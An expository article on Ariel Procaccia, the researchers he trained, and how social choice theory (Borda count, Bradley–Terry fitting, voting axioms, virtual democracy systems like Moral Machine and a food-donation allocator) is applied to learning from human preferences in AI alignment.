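# Ariel Procaccia, his students, and social choice theory in AI alignment

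## Procaccia, the researchers he trained, and the voting theory they use

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that combine individual preferences into a collective decision. It applies to elections, to housemates splitting rent and, more recently, to companies training AI systems on the judgments of many people. Ariel Procaccia works on the computational side of the field. According to his homepage, he holds an endowed chair in computer science at Harvard and also works as a visiting researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs. He joined Carnegie Mellon University in 2011 and moved to Harvard in January 2020. He edited the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (2016) with Felix Brandt, Vincent Conitzer, Ulle Endriss and Jérôme Lang. He has also built public tools based on the theory, including Spliddit, a website for dividing rent and goods fairly, and Panelot, which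 selects citizens' assemblies by lot.

### The people he trained

Procaccia's *Alumni* page lists eleven former doctoral students and nine former postdocs. Nine of the twenty have at least a loose connection to the use of voting theory in AI.

| Name | Role with Procaccia | Post | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nisarg Shah | PhD, Carnegie Mellon, 2016 | Associate professor, Toronto | Voting, fair division, algorithmic fairness |
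| Nika Haghtalab | PhD, Carnegie Mellon, 2018 | Associate professor, UC Berkeley | Theory of machine learning |
| Ritesh Noothigattu | PhD, Carnegie Mellon, 2020 | Applied scientist, Uber | Learning models of people's preferences |
| Anson Kahng | PhD, Carnegie Mellon, 2021 | Assistant professor, Rochester | Voting |
| Paul Gölz | PhD, Carnegie Mellon, 2022 | Assistant professor, Cornell | Citizens' assemblies, fair allocation |
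| Bailey Flanigan | PhD, Carnegie Mellon, 2024 | Assistant professor, MIT | Citizens' assemblies |
| Daniel Halpern | PhD, Harvard, 2025 | Google Research; assistant professor at Toronto from 2027 | Voting, fair division, alignment |
| Dominik Peters | Postdoc, Harvard, 2019–2021 | Researcher, CNRS (France) | Voting, fair division |
| Evi Micha | Postdoc, Harvard, 2023–2024 | Assistant professor, University of Southern California | Fair division and clustering, alignment |

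Micha was a postdoc, not a student, and had already published research when she arrived. Shah's CV lists papers with her from 2020 onwards. Haghtalab had two advisers, Procaccia and Avrim Blum. For several of the nine, AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend and value) is a side interest at most. Flanigan and Gölz became known for algorithms for choosing citizens' assemblies, the randomly selected panels that deliberate on public policy. Shah's conference papers from 2018 to early 2025 deal mostly with voting, fair division and fairness, and none has language models or human feedback in its title.

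### From comparisons to a trained model

Voting theory entered alignment through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer in comparisons. Nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are much better at recognising a good answer, which is the ability RLHF relies on.

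It begins with a language model already trained on a large body of text. The developer generates two responses to a prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. Many annotators do this for many prompts.

The developer then fits a reward model, a learned function that scores responses and stands in for human judgment during the rest of training. The usual statistical tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response grows with the difference in reward. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of responses a and b, then

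P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by one unit, the option with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by two, it has an 88% chance. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

Last, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-reward responses more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β·r), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses. When β is large, a small difference in reward can move a lot of probability, so a questionable reward can have a large effect on which responses the language model produces.

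### Why disagreement turns fitting into voting

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a single scale of quality and treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared truth. The idea goes back to the marquis de Condorcet, who in the eighteenth century described votes as noisy estimates of a correct ranking. In Muehlhauser's interview *Ariel Procaccia on economics and computation* (2014), Procaccia called this view questionable for political elections, "where opinions are subjective", but "a perfect fit" for certain kinds of crowdsourcing. RLHF combines factual judgments, such as whether a sum is correct, with largely subjective ones, such as whether an answer about abortion is good.

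When people's values differ, giving each response a single score settles their disagreement one way or another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this problem "hidden context": something affects the annotator's choice, but the reward model never receives it. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Because each comparison records only which response someone preferred, and not how strongly, the assistant learns to mention the grant less, even though this helps most users slightly and harms poorer students a great deal.

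In that example the majority got its way. With three or more options it may not, and a small case from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, makes this concrete. Five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters rank it above the other options, gives the following:

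- Red scores 7. All five voters put it above green, and two put it above blue.
- Blue scores 6. Three voters put it above red, and the same three put it above green.
- Green scores 2, from the two voters who put it above blue.

Red wins, although three of the five voters prefer blue to red and three prefer blue to green. Blue is a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every rival head to head. Nobody ranks green first, but removing it would change the result, and blue would beat red by three votes to two.

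A Bradley–Terry fit puts the colours in the same order. Five voters and three pairs make fifteen comparisons, and if green's reward is set at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.24 for blue and 1.55 for red. With these rewards, the model predicts that people choose red over blue about 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. The fit is less accurate on that pair because it must also account for red's unanimous win over green.

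### The theorem and its age

A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. For a single prompt, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in order of their Borda scores, provided that each response can have any reward, independently of the others, and that the share of people preferring each response to each other one is known exactly.

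Halpern and colleagues prove this in a few lines. At the best fit, the total wins the model predicts for each response against all its opponents must equal its actual total; otherwise a small change in its reward would improve the fit. Predicted and actual wins can still differ for a single pair, which is how 40% became 58% above. Since raising a response's reward raises its predicted chance of beating each opponent, ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

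All of the pure mathematics here predates Procaccia's work on machine ethics and language models, and neither he nor anyone in his group discovered it. Halpern and colleagues trace the central identity to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, with several independent rediscoveries, including one by Bradley and Terry in 1952. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), contains the version closest to the modern theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF in December 2023.

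The theorem also covers less than the slogan "RLHF is Borda count" suggests. A working reward model uses one set of parameters for all prompts and responses, so it can't set each response's reward independently, and it learns from a sparse sample of comparisons. Some developers also reduce the annotators' choices on each pair to a majority vote before fitting. This turns the procedure into a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. Under that rule, blue would come first.

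Red is not obviously the wrong answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think an aligned model should return blue because the majority wants it, but two of the five voters rank blue last and none ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower but stronger support, which is attractive if the aim is compromise. The standard complaint is that it also favours bland responses over distinctive ones. People who disagree about red and blue disagree about the purpose of a collective decision, and more data on colour preferences would not settle that.

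Voters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the three blue supporters falsely rank red last, the scores become blue 6, green 5, red 4, and blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators in RLHF can likewise have a reason to misreport. Changing the voting rule would not remove the problem altogether because, as Procaccia told Muehlhauser, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out "reasonable" voting rules that nobody can manipulate.

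### Two axioms

Every way of learning from preferences is in effect a collective decision rule, a point that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes about alignment methods in general. Social choice theorists compare such rules using axioms, which are precisely stated properties that a rule should satisfy on every input. Two axioms recur in the work of Procaccia's group on learning from comparisons.

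Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B. All five voters prefer red to green, so the collective ranking must put red above green. This is a very weak requirement, and every standard voting rule meets it in the ordinary setting.

Pairwise majority consistency requires a rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if that ranking is achievable. Majorities prefer blue to red, blue to green, and red to green, so the required ranking is blue, red, green. Borda count fails because it returns red, blue, green. The axiom doesn't apply when majority preferences form a cycle. If one person ranks red, blue, green, a second green, red, blue, and a third blue, green, red, then majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red, and no ranking agrees with all three. The axiom also doesn't apply when the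 majority's ranking is not achievable, which can happen if the reward model can express only some rankings.

In 2020 Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested a broad family of statistical models, including Bradley–Terry, against versions of these axioms. Each option had its own free score. They proved that fitting such models satisfies Pareto efficiency and monotonicity, which means that an extra comparison won by A can only help A. It fails pairwise majority consistency because, they explained, matching a strong preference in one comparison can mean overriding a majority in another. This explanation fits the colours example well. They did not consider their counterexamples pathological, and concluded only that such models may not suit every use.

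They were motivated by practical systems that researchers were then building. Some pooled many people's comparisons to help decide who receives a kidney, and others let learned models of people vote on new cases, an approach called virtual democracy. Four years later, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of test to the reward learning in RLHF.

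### What counts as evidence of influence

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether today's work on alignment and voting can be traced back to Procaccia, as the table of trainees and the series of papers might suggest, but each kind has a gap.

Being supervised by Procaccia shows that someone learned methods from him, but not what they later applied those methods to. Shah finished his doctorate in 2016, a year before Paul Christiano and colleagues published the paper that most work on RLHF cites, so he cannot have become interested in RLHF as a student. He then spent a year at Harvard under other supervisors, David Parkes and Yiling Chen.

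Co-authorship is better evidence that people worked together than of who had the idea. Authors in this field are usually listed alphabetically, as in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, so the order of names doesn't show who led the work. The former trainees also write with one another. Shah published a paper on voting with Kahng and Peters in 2022 and one on participatory budgeting with Flanigan in 2025, neither with Procaccia. These collaborations could reflect a school that Procaccia founded, or a field small enough that everyone meets.

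Attendance at a workshop is weaker still, because the people most likely to come are those already working on the question.

Citations give some evidence of influence, but they must be read closely. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and two universities, cite the 2024 axioms paper in the first sentence of their abstract. When they describe the trend of viewing alignment through social choice, they name three other papers alongside it, and they credit the Borda result to Siththaranjan and colleagues. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that nine independent papers linking social choice with RLHF appeared between September 2023 and May 2024, while they were working on their project. Conitzer, who edited the *Handbook* with Procaccia but was never his student, also argued for the connection that year, and he had co-written a paper on moral decision-making frameworks for AI in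 2017.

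## Letting learned models of people vote: the Moral Machine and food donation systems

Between 2017 and 2020, before developers trained large language models with RLHF at scale, Procaccia's group tried a more literal form of voting in AI. They learned a model of each person's preferences from a sample of that person's choices, then let the models vote on new decisions. They later called this virtual democracy. The models can vote when there is no time to ask people, as when a car's brakes have just failed, or when asking them about every decision is impractical, as when a charity allocates food donations.

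The idea of letting learned models of people vote came from earlier work. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) credits Joshua Greene and co-authors with first connecting computational social choice to machine ethics, in 2016. In 2017, Conitzer and four co-authors suggested that learned models of several people's moral views could vote on what an AI system should do, and that individual moral mistakes might cancel out. Meanwhile, Rachel Freedman, Conitzer and others were working on kidney exchange. They asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of patient and used the answers to break ties between equally large sets of transplants, but their system did not involve a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues contributed a working implementation on a very large dataset and a theorem about the final vote.

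### From driving dilemmas to a decision

The data came from Moral Machine, a website built at the MIT Media Lab to study how people judge dilemmas for driverless cars. In each dilemma, the car's brakes have failed and it must sacrifice one of two groups, for example its passengers or pedestrians crossing on a green light. The dataset contains 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, an average of about 14 each.

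The researchers then learned a model of each voter. They described every outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many elderly men or female doctors it involved and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and estimated how much weight the voter gave to each number. If β is the voter's list of weights and x and z are two outcomes, then

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·(x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. A difference of one unit gives an 84% chance of choosing the better outcome, compared with 73% under Bradley–Terry.

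A car with a split second to act cannot run 1.3 million models, so the researchers averaged the models' weights to form a single summary model. When a new dilemma arises, the car applies a voting rule to the preferences that the summary model predicts.

They proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters at this point. The option with the highest utility in the summary model wins or ties for first under Borda count, Copeland's rule and any other rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. If a has a higher utility than b, then under the summary model any ranking with a above b is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two exchanged, so no such rule can choose b and reject a. Under Borda count or Copeland's rule, removing a losing option also cannot change the winner, which rules out the kind of reversal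 in the three-colour example.

This result holds because averaging the voters' models has already resolved the disagreements between them. The same rules could still give different answers if they were applied to the individual models.

The researchers tested how much is lost by averaging the individual models into a summary model. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model picked the same winner as a Borda vote over rankings sampled from the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes, and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. These figures do not measure whether the individual models matched what people believed. The researchers could not test that, since nobody knows how the 1.3 million voters would have voted on the new dilemmas.

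In their simulations with artificial voters, the learned models led to the right winner 74.6% of the time with 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter. Moral Machine had more features and fewer comparisons. But the simulations had only 20 voters, and random errors tend to cancel as the number of voters grows, though errors that all the models share do not. The website recorded gender and profession, which many people would want a car to ignore, and left out the probability and degree of harm, which they would want it to consider. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged both problems and described the system as a proof of concept.

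### Dividing donated food

The group next built a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer but could mean longer drives. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people involved to settle this trade-off.

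They worked for a year with 23 participants: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a married couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, poverty rate and the date of the last donation. Fifteen also wrote their own scoring rule, and of these, ten chose the learned model to represent them and five chose their rule. On 50 new comparisons per person, the learned models predicted 83% of choices on average, ranging from 56% to 94%.

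When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and Borda count combines the rankings. Nearly all participants wanted staff to have the most influence because staff know the whole operation. Averaging the participants' proposals gave staff 46% of the vote, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each individual employee's model carried about five times as much weight as the model of someone from a recipient organisation. The software shows the top twelve recipients to a dispatcher, who makes the final decision.

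To evaluate the system, Lee and colleagues ran it on 1,760 donations that the charity had already allocated between March and August 2018.

| Measure | Staff decisions | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
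| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance per delivery | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system did better on every measure, including distance, which the charity had feared would get worse. But this was a simulation with only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, and the system had not yet been deployed. Lee and colleagues also did not compare Borda count with another voting rule, or the collective system with a single employee's model. The improvement may therefore come more from applying any consistent rule that considers need than from voting.

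Participants generally said that taking part made the algorithm seem fairer, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

### Why the food system used Borda count

In RLHF, fitting the model produces an order resembling Borda count without anyone choosing it. The food system's designers chose Borda count deliberately, and *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) explains why. The system had about two dozen voters and didn't need an instant answer, so the individual models could vote directly, and the choice of rule mattered again. Because the models make mistakes, Kahng and colleagues wanted a rule that would probably give the same result on the predicted preferences as on the true ones.

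They assumed that each voter has a true ranking and that the learned model produces a noisy copy of it. The probability of a given copy is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer φ is to 0, the more accurate the learned model. Statisticians call this noise model the Mallows model. It suits the problem because researchers train the voter models on pairwise comparisons and measure their accuracy on them too.

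They proved that under Borda count, if the average scores of two options are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that no rule with pairwise majority consistency has a comparable guarantee, even when the majorities are large.

An example based on their proof shows why. Suppose 100 people rank ten options. Of these, 54 put A first and B second, and the other 46 put B first and A last, so a majority prefers A to B. Suppose also that the models get neighbouring options the wrong way round 10% of the time. About five of the 54 models will put B above A, but almost none of the other 46 will make the opposite mistake, because A and B are at opposite ends of those rankings. A's support falls to about 49, so the majority now prefers B. The Borda scores are 486 for A and 846 for B, and a few swaps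 between neighbours barely change them.

Borda count consistently picks B here despite noise, but most voters prefer A to B. Robustness in this sense means that a rule gives the same answer with or without noise, which doesn't help someone who thinks A should win. The proof also assumes that the models' errors are independent. If all the models lack the same important fact about a recipient, they will err in the same direction, and no voting rule will remove those errors.

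### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) criticised the averaging step in the Moral Machine system in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. They considered a population of two groups, where everyone within a group has the same preferences, and asked how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

Even if everyone is honest, a minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population. By their formulas, a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes if the groups disagree about half of all possible pairs of outcomes, and only about 13% if they disagree about five-sixths of them. Only the direction of the averaged weights affects decisions, and when two groups want nearly opposite things, averaging in the minority's weights mostly shrinks the majority's weights and does little to change their direction.

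Strategic voting makes matters worse for the minority. The majority can offset whatever the minority reports by exaggerating in the other direction until the average equals the majority's true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, no stable outcome exists.

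The result about honest voters applies fairly directly to the Moral Machine system, although real groups are not uniform. The result about strategy matters less for the data already collected, because visitors to a research website had little reason to exaggerate. They would have a reason if real cars used the system's decisions. Neither theorem covers the food system, which holds a Borda vote on each donation. Lee and colleagues argued in 2019 that manipulating it was "virtually impossible" because the same model votes on many unpredictable decisions, but they wanted this tested in practice. Feffer and colleagues caution that replacing averaging with Borda count does not necessarily solve the problem of strategic voting.

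Averaging has no obvious replacement. Taking the median of each weight discourages individuals from misreporting, but in the two-group model the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following the preferences of one person picked at random is proportional and gives nobody a reason to lie, but the outcome depends heavily on chance. Pairwise majority consistency would not help either, because with two uniform groups it requires the majority's ranking every time. Averaging leaves the minority its 26% only because it violates this axiom, so anyone who shares the concern of Feffer and colleagues has a reason to doubt that the axiom is desirable.

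### Whose views count

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute objects to an earlier stage of the process. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI system to follow. Designers must decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation), and different decisions lead to different results. His argument applies well to both voting systems, although the article, which first appeared online in September 2017, was criticizing broader proposals for AI that acts on society's values, not either system.

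The clearest case is standing, meaning who gets a vote. The people who ate the donated food had no vote in the food system. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these recipients and that the recipients knew little about how deliveries work, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The participants decided how much each group's vote should count, but someone first had to decide who would participate. The Moral Machine system gave a vote to whoever visited a website.

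The food study also produced good evidence that the way people's values are measured can affect the result. One employee's learned model gave more weight to practical matters such as travel time, while the scoring rule she wrote herself favoured poorer areas. She said that the comparisons made her think about daily operations and that writing a rule made her think about ideals. Both reflected her sincere views, and Borda count provides no way to choose which should be used to vote on her behalf.

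Every method of making collective decisions, including an ordinary election, requires a choice about who takes part, so Baum's argument is not specific to voting by models. It is a stronger objection to Noothigattu and colleagues, who presented their system's choice as the outcome that society regards as least catastrophic. Baum denies that anyone can make this kind of claim without further ethical assumptions. The argument is a weaker objection to Lee and colleagues, who claimed mainly that the people affected had a say and found the process fair, which does not depend on society having a single view.

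### From building systems to testing models

Both systems used the Thurstone–Mosteller model to turn choices into utilities, and their designers judged it mainly by how well it predicted choices. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia judged such models by voting axioms instead. They considered a single model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons, where the fitting determines whose preferences prevail because there is no separate vote.

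These models fail an axiom called pairwise majority consistency. Only a year earlier, Kahng, Noothigattu, Procaccia and their co-authors had recommended Borda count over all the voting rules that satisfy it. The two papers do not contradict each other, but together they show that a rule that always follows a consistent majority cannot also have the robustness to prediction errors that Kahng and colleagues wanted. The 2020 results did not cover options scored by their features, which is how both voting systems had scored them. The group took up that case in 2024.

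## The 2024 paper on axioms for reward learning, and its critics

In 2024 Ge and colleagues studied the case that the 2020 results left out, in which a response's score must be computed from its features. They proved that reward learning can then violate Pareto optimality, which it satisfies when each response's score can be set independently.

When annotators hold different values, there is no hidden truth for a Bradley–Terry fit to estimate. Ge and colleagues argue that axioms may then be the more suitable test. We can check whether a rule satisfies an axiom even if no correct answer exists.

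### Linear social choice

The 2024 paper introduces a setting called linear social choice. Each response is a list of numbers describing its features, and each voter has a list of weights, one per feature. A voter's score for a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The collective ranking must also come from a single list of weights.

This resembles one way of building a reward model, in which developers remove the last layer of a pretrained language model and train a simple linear scorer in its place. Developers often retrain the rest of the network too. Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case.

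The restriction to linear reward functions rules out most rankings. For the six responses in the example below, only 20 of the 720 possible rankings come from such a function. Ordinary voting rules, including Borda count, can return one of the other 700, so they need modification to work here.

### How the fit reverses a unanimous preference

The example is a variant of the one in Ge and colleagues' proof, with numbers small enough to check by hand. Two thirds of the voters have direction (1, 1), so they rank responses by the sum of the two features. The other third have direction (−1, 0), so they ignore the second feature and want as little of the first as possible. Responses a′, b′ and c′ are near-copies of a, b and c.

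| Response | Features | Score for two thirds of voters | Score for one third of voters | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.93 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.005, 0.01) | 0.005 | 0.005 | −0.002 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every voter prefers c′ to c, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts c′ below c.

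To see why, start with a, b and c alone. Two thirds of voters prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c. The best fit places b midway between the other two, so let t be the gap in reward between neighbours. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for a must equal its actual wins, 2/3 against b plus 2/3 against c:

σ(t) + σ(2t) = 4/3, where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The solution is t ≈ 0.47, since σ(0.47) ≈ 0.615 and σ(0.94) ≈ 0.719. A direction (x, y) produces these rewards if 2x + y = 0.94 and x + y = 0.47, so (x, y) = (0.47, 0).

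Adding the near-copies turns each of the three comparisons into four almost identical ones, which together favour the same direction as before. The comparison between c′ and c hardly affects the fit, because the two points are so close that the penalty is about 0.69 whichever one ranks higher. The fitted direction therefore moves only slightly, to about (0.46, 0.01), and the score of c′ is −0.005 × 0.46 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about −0.002.

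With free scores, the fit would put c′ above c, because it would follow the Borda order, and c′ wins every comparison that c wins and also beats c. A correct linear answer also exists, since direction (1, 1) puts c′ above c and agrees with the majority on every pair. The fit therefore violates pairwise majority consistency as well.

Ge and colleagues prove that the same two failures can occur with essentially any convex loss, meaning a penalty that grows at a steady or increasing rate as the reward difference moves further in the wrong direction. Examples include the Bradley–Terry loss and the hinge loss common in machine learning. The theorem assumes that every voter ranks every response, so the failures do not come from missing data.

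The theorem does not show that the failures are large or common. In the example, the fitted model predicts that 49.9% of people prefer c′ to c, when the true figure is 100%, but the two responses are nearly the same. The proof relies on such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but say the axiom matters because violating it means ignoring the strongest possible sign of consensus.

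In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) distinguish between requiring a rule to be Pareto-efficient and requiring a particular outcome to be Pareto-optimal. Ge and colleagues show that the rule fails the first requirement. A developer with one dataset may care more about the second, and a rule that violates the axiom on some inputs can still respect every unanimous preference in that dataset.

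### The repaired rule

One possible remedy is to replace the annotators' choices on each pair with a majority vote before fitting, as some developers already do. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores pairwise majority consistency. It does not restore Pareto optimality, and neither does any other linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority.

A rule that uses only majorities treats a majority of 51% the same as one of 100%. This is harmless in ordinary voting, where Copeland's rule is of this kind and still satisfies Pareto optimality. In the linear setting, the majority's ranking may be impossible to produce, in which case the rule must go against the majority on at least one pair. If the voters were unanimous on that pair, the rule violates Pareto optimality.

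The rule that Ge and colleagues propose, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, adds the missing information:

1. Give each response a Copeland score, the number of other responses that a majority ranks below it.
2. Discard every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference or that no linear reward function can produce.
3. From the rankings that remain, put the response with the highest Copeland score first if any of them allows it, and otherwise the next highest. Fill each later position in the same way.

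Step 2 always leaves at least one ranking, because each voter's own ranking passes both tests. In the example, the Copeland scores run from 5 for a down to 0 for c, and the rule returns the majority's ranking, with c′ above c. The rule satisfies both axioms, and a computer can run it in reasonable time by solving a series of small linear programs.

Even if the rule produces the same ranking for two separate groups of voters, it can return a different one when their votes are combined. A linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the achievable ranking with the fewest disagreements with voters, avoids this problem but violates Pareto optimality, the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. Adding that requirement brings the problem back.

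The rule also determines only the order of the responses, and many reward functions give the same order. Reinforcement learning depends on the sizes of the rewards too, so a developer would still have to choose those sizes. Ge and colleagues say that their results are theoretical and they did not set out to "outperform" existing methods. They offer the axioms as a way for researchers and engineers to examine the methods they use.

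### Larger models or better data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, tested the obvious objection that linear reward functions are too simple. They proved that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on the size of its parameters.

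These proofs first fix how flexible the reward function can be, then construct a set of responses on which it fails. Hollender and Kraiczy's construction needs 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a different reason to doubt that larger models solve the aggregation problem. A richer representation distinguishes responses that a coarse one treats as the same, but this can expose majority cycles that no single score can reproduce. In experiments on three preference datasets, total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. The tradeoff concerns how well a reward fits pooled preferences, not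 whether it respects unanimity.

Hollender and Kraiczy had more success with the data. They attribute the failure to a limit on how far the fitted rewards can separate responses overall. The limit arises because voters disagree, so large rewards in any disputed direction worsen the fit. Within that limit, the fit gives priority to comparisons that are frequent or that involve very different responses. In the example, 12 of the 15 pairs compare responses from different clusters, and they easily outweigh the one unanimous pair.

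They then considered an ideal dataset in which the differences between compared responses are spread evenly over all directions and have the same length. For linear rewards, fitting a convex loss to such data satisfies Pareto optimality if at least two voters have different directions. Pareto optimality can fail if the lengths vary, even when the directions are uniform.

For Bradley–Terry, the fitted direction in this ideal case is the average of the voters' directions, each scaled to length 1. In the example, that average is about (0.14, 0.47), which puts c′ above c. But critics attacked the Moral Machine system for averaging too, because averaging gives a minority less than its share of influence. Pareto optimality does not protect a minority whose preferences the majority does not share.

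Pairwise majority consistency still fails on the ideal dataset, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable there. With two groups of voters, the axiom requires the rule to follow the larger group entirely, so the result switches completely when one group's share falls from 51% to 49%. A compromise that shifts gradually with the size of the groups seems at least as reasonable. Their work thus supports one of the two axioms in the 2024 paper and weakens the case for the other.

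### An axiom that changed the training loss

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) also keeps the usual method of minimising a loss, but changes how much each response counts. Its axiom, robustness to approximate clones, requires that adding a near-duplicate of an existing response barely changes the learned rewards. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and the number of paraphrases is little evidence of what people want.

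Borda count violates the axiom. In the earlier example of five people ranking colours, red scored 7 and blue 6. Suppose three near-identical shades of blue join the list, and people are evenly split among the four blues. Each new shade adds 2 points to red's score, because two voters prefer red to it, and 2.5 to blue's. Blue now leads 13.5 to 13, although nobody has changed their mind. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit also violates it.

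They correct this by weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Near-duplicates split a region, so each counts for less. The new loss multiplies each comparison's term by the weights of both responses. If the four blues share the weight of one colour, red comes first again.

To test this, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance differently. Under the standard loss, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions of art overtook them once the researchers added near-duplicates. Under the weighted loss, the averages barely changed.

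This is the clearest case in the group's work of an axiom leading to a change developers could make to an existing training procedure. There is still little evidence of its practical value, because Procaccia and colleagues designed the experiment to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how often clones cause trouble in real data. The guarantee also depends on how the developer measures similarity between responses. Two answers that differ by the word "not" may be close in one representation and far apart in another, and the axiom does not determine which representation is right.

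### Do the axioms fit the way RLHF works?

Some critics question whether voting theory describes RLHF accurately enough for its axioms to matter. Xiao and colleagues reached a result more favourable to RLHF in 2025. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, they found that when a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and picks a Condorcet winner if there is one.

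The number of labels can matter. For example, if each pair has only one label, the majority choice is that one person's choice. If the labels on all pairs are consistent with a single ranking, the top response wins every comparison, the next wins all but one, and so on, so Borda count and the majority give the same ranking.

But this is a majority of labels, which need not match the majority of people. In the six-response example, if a random voter labels each pair, the chance that all 14 disputed labels match what most voters prefer is about 0.3%. The result reported by Dong and colleagues also concerns majority axioms and does not remove the failure of Pareto optimality in linear models.

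*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists the main differences between voting and RLHF. Ge and colleagues deal with some of them.

| | Voting | RLHF | Model of Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Samples from endless possible prompts and responses | A finite list, described by features |
| Input | Usually a full ranking from every voter | A few comparisons each, from people who may not be representative | A full ranking from every voter |
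| Goal | One winner or a short list | A score for any response, including unseen ones | A ranking produced by a linear reward function |
| Test | Axioms, or the benefit voters get | Accuracy on new cases | Axioms on the listed responses |

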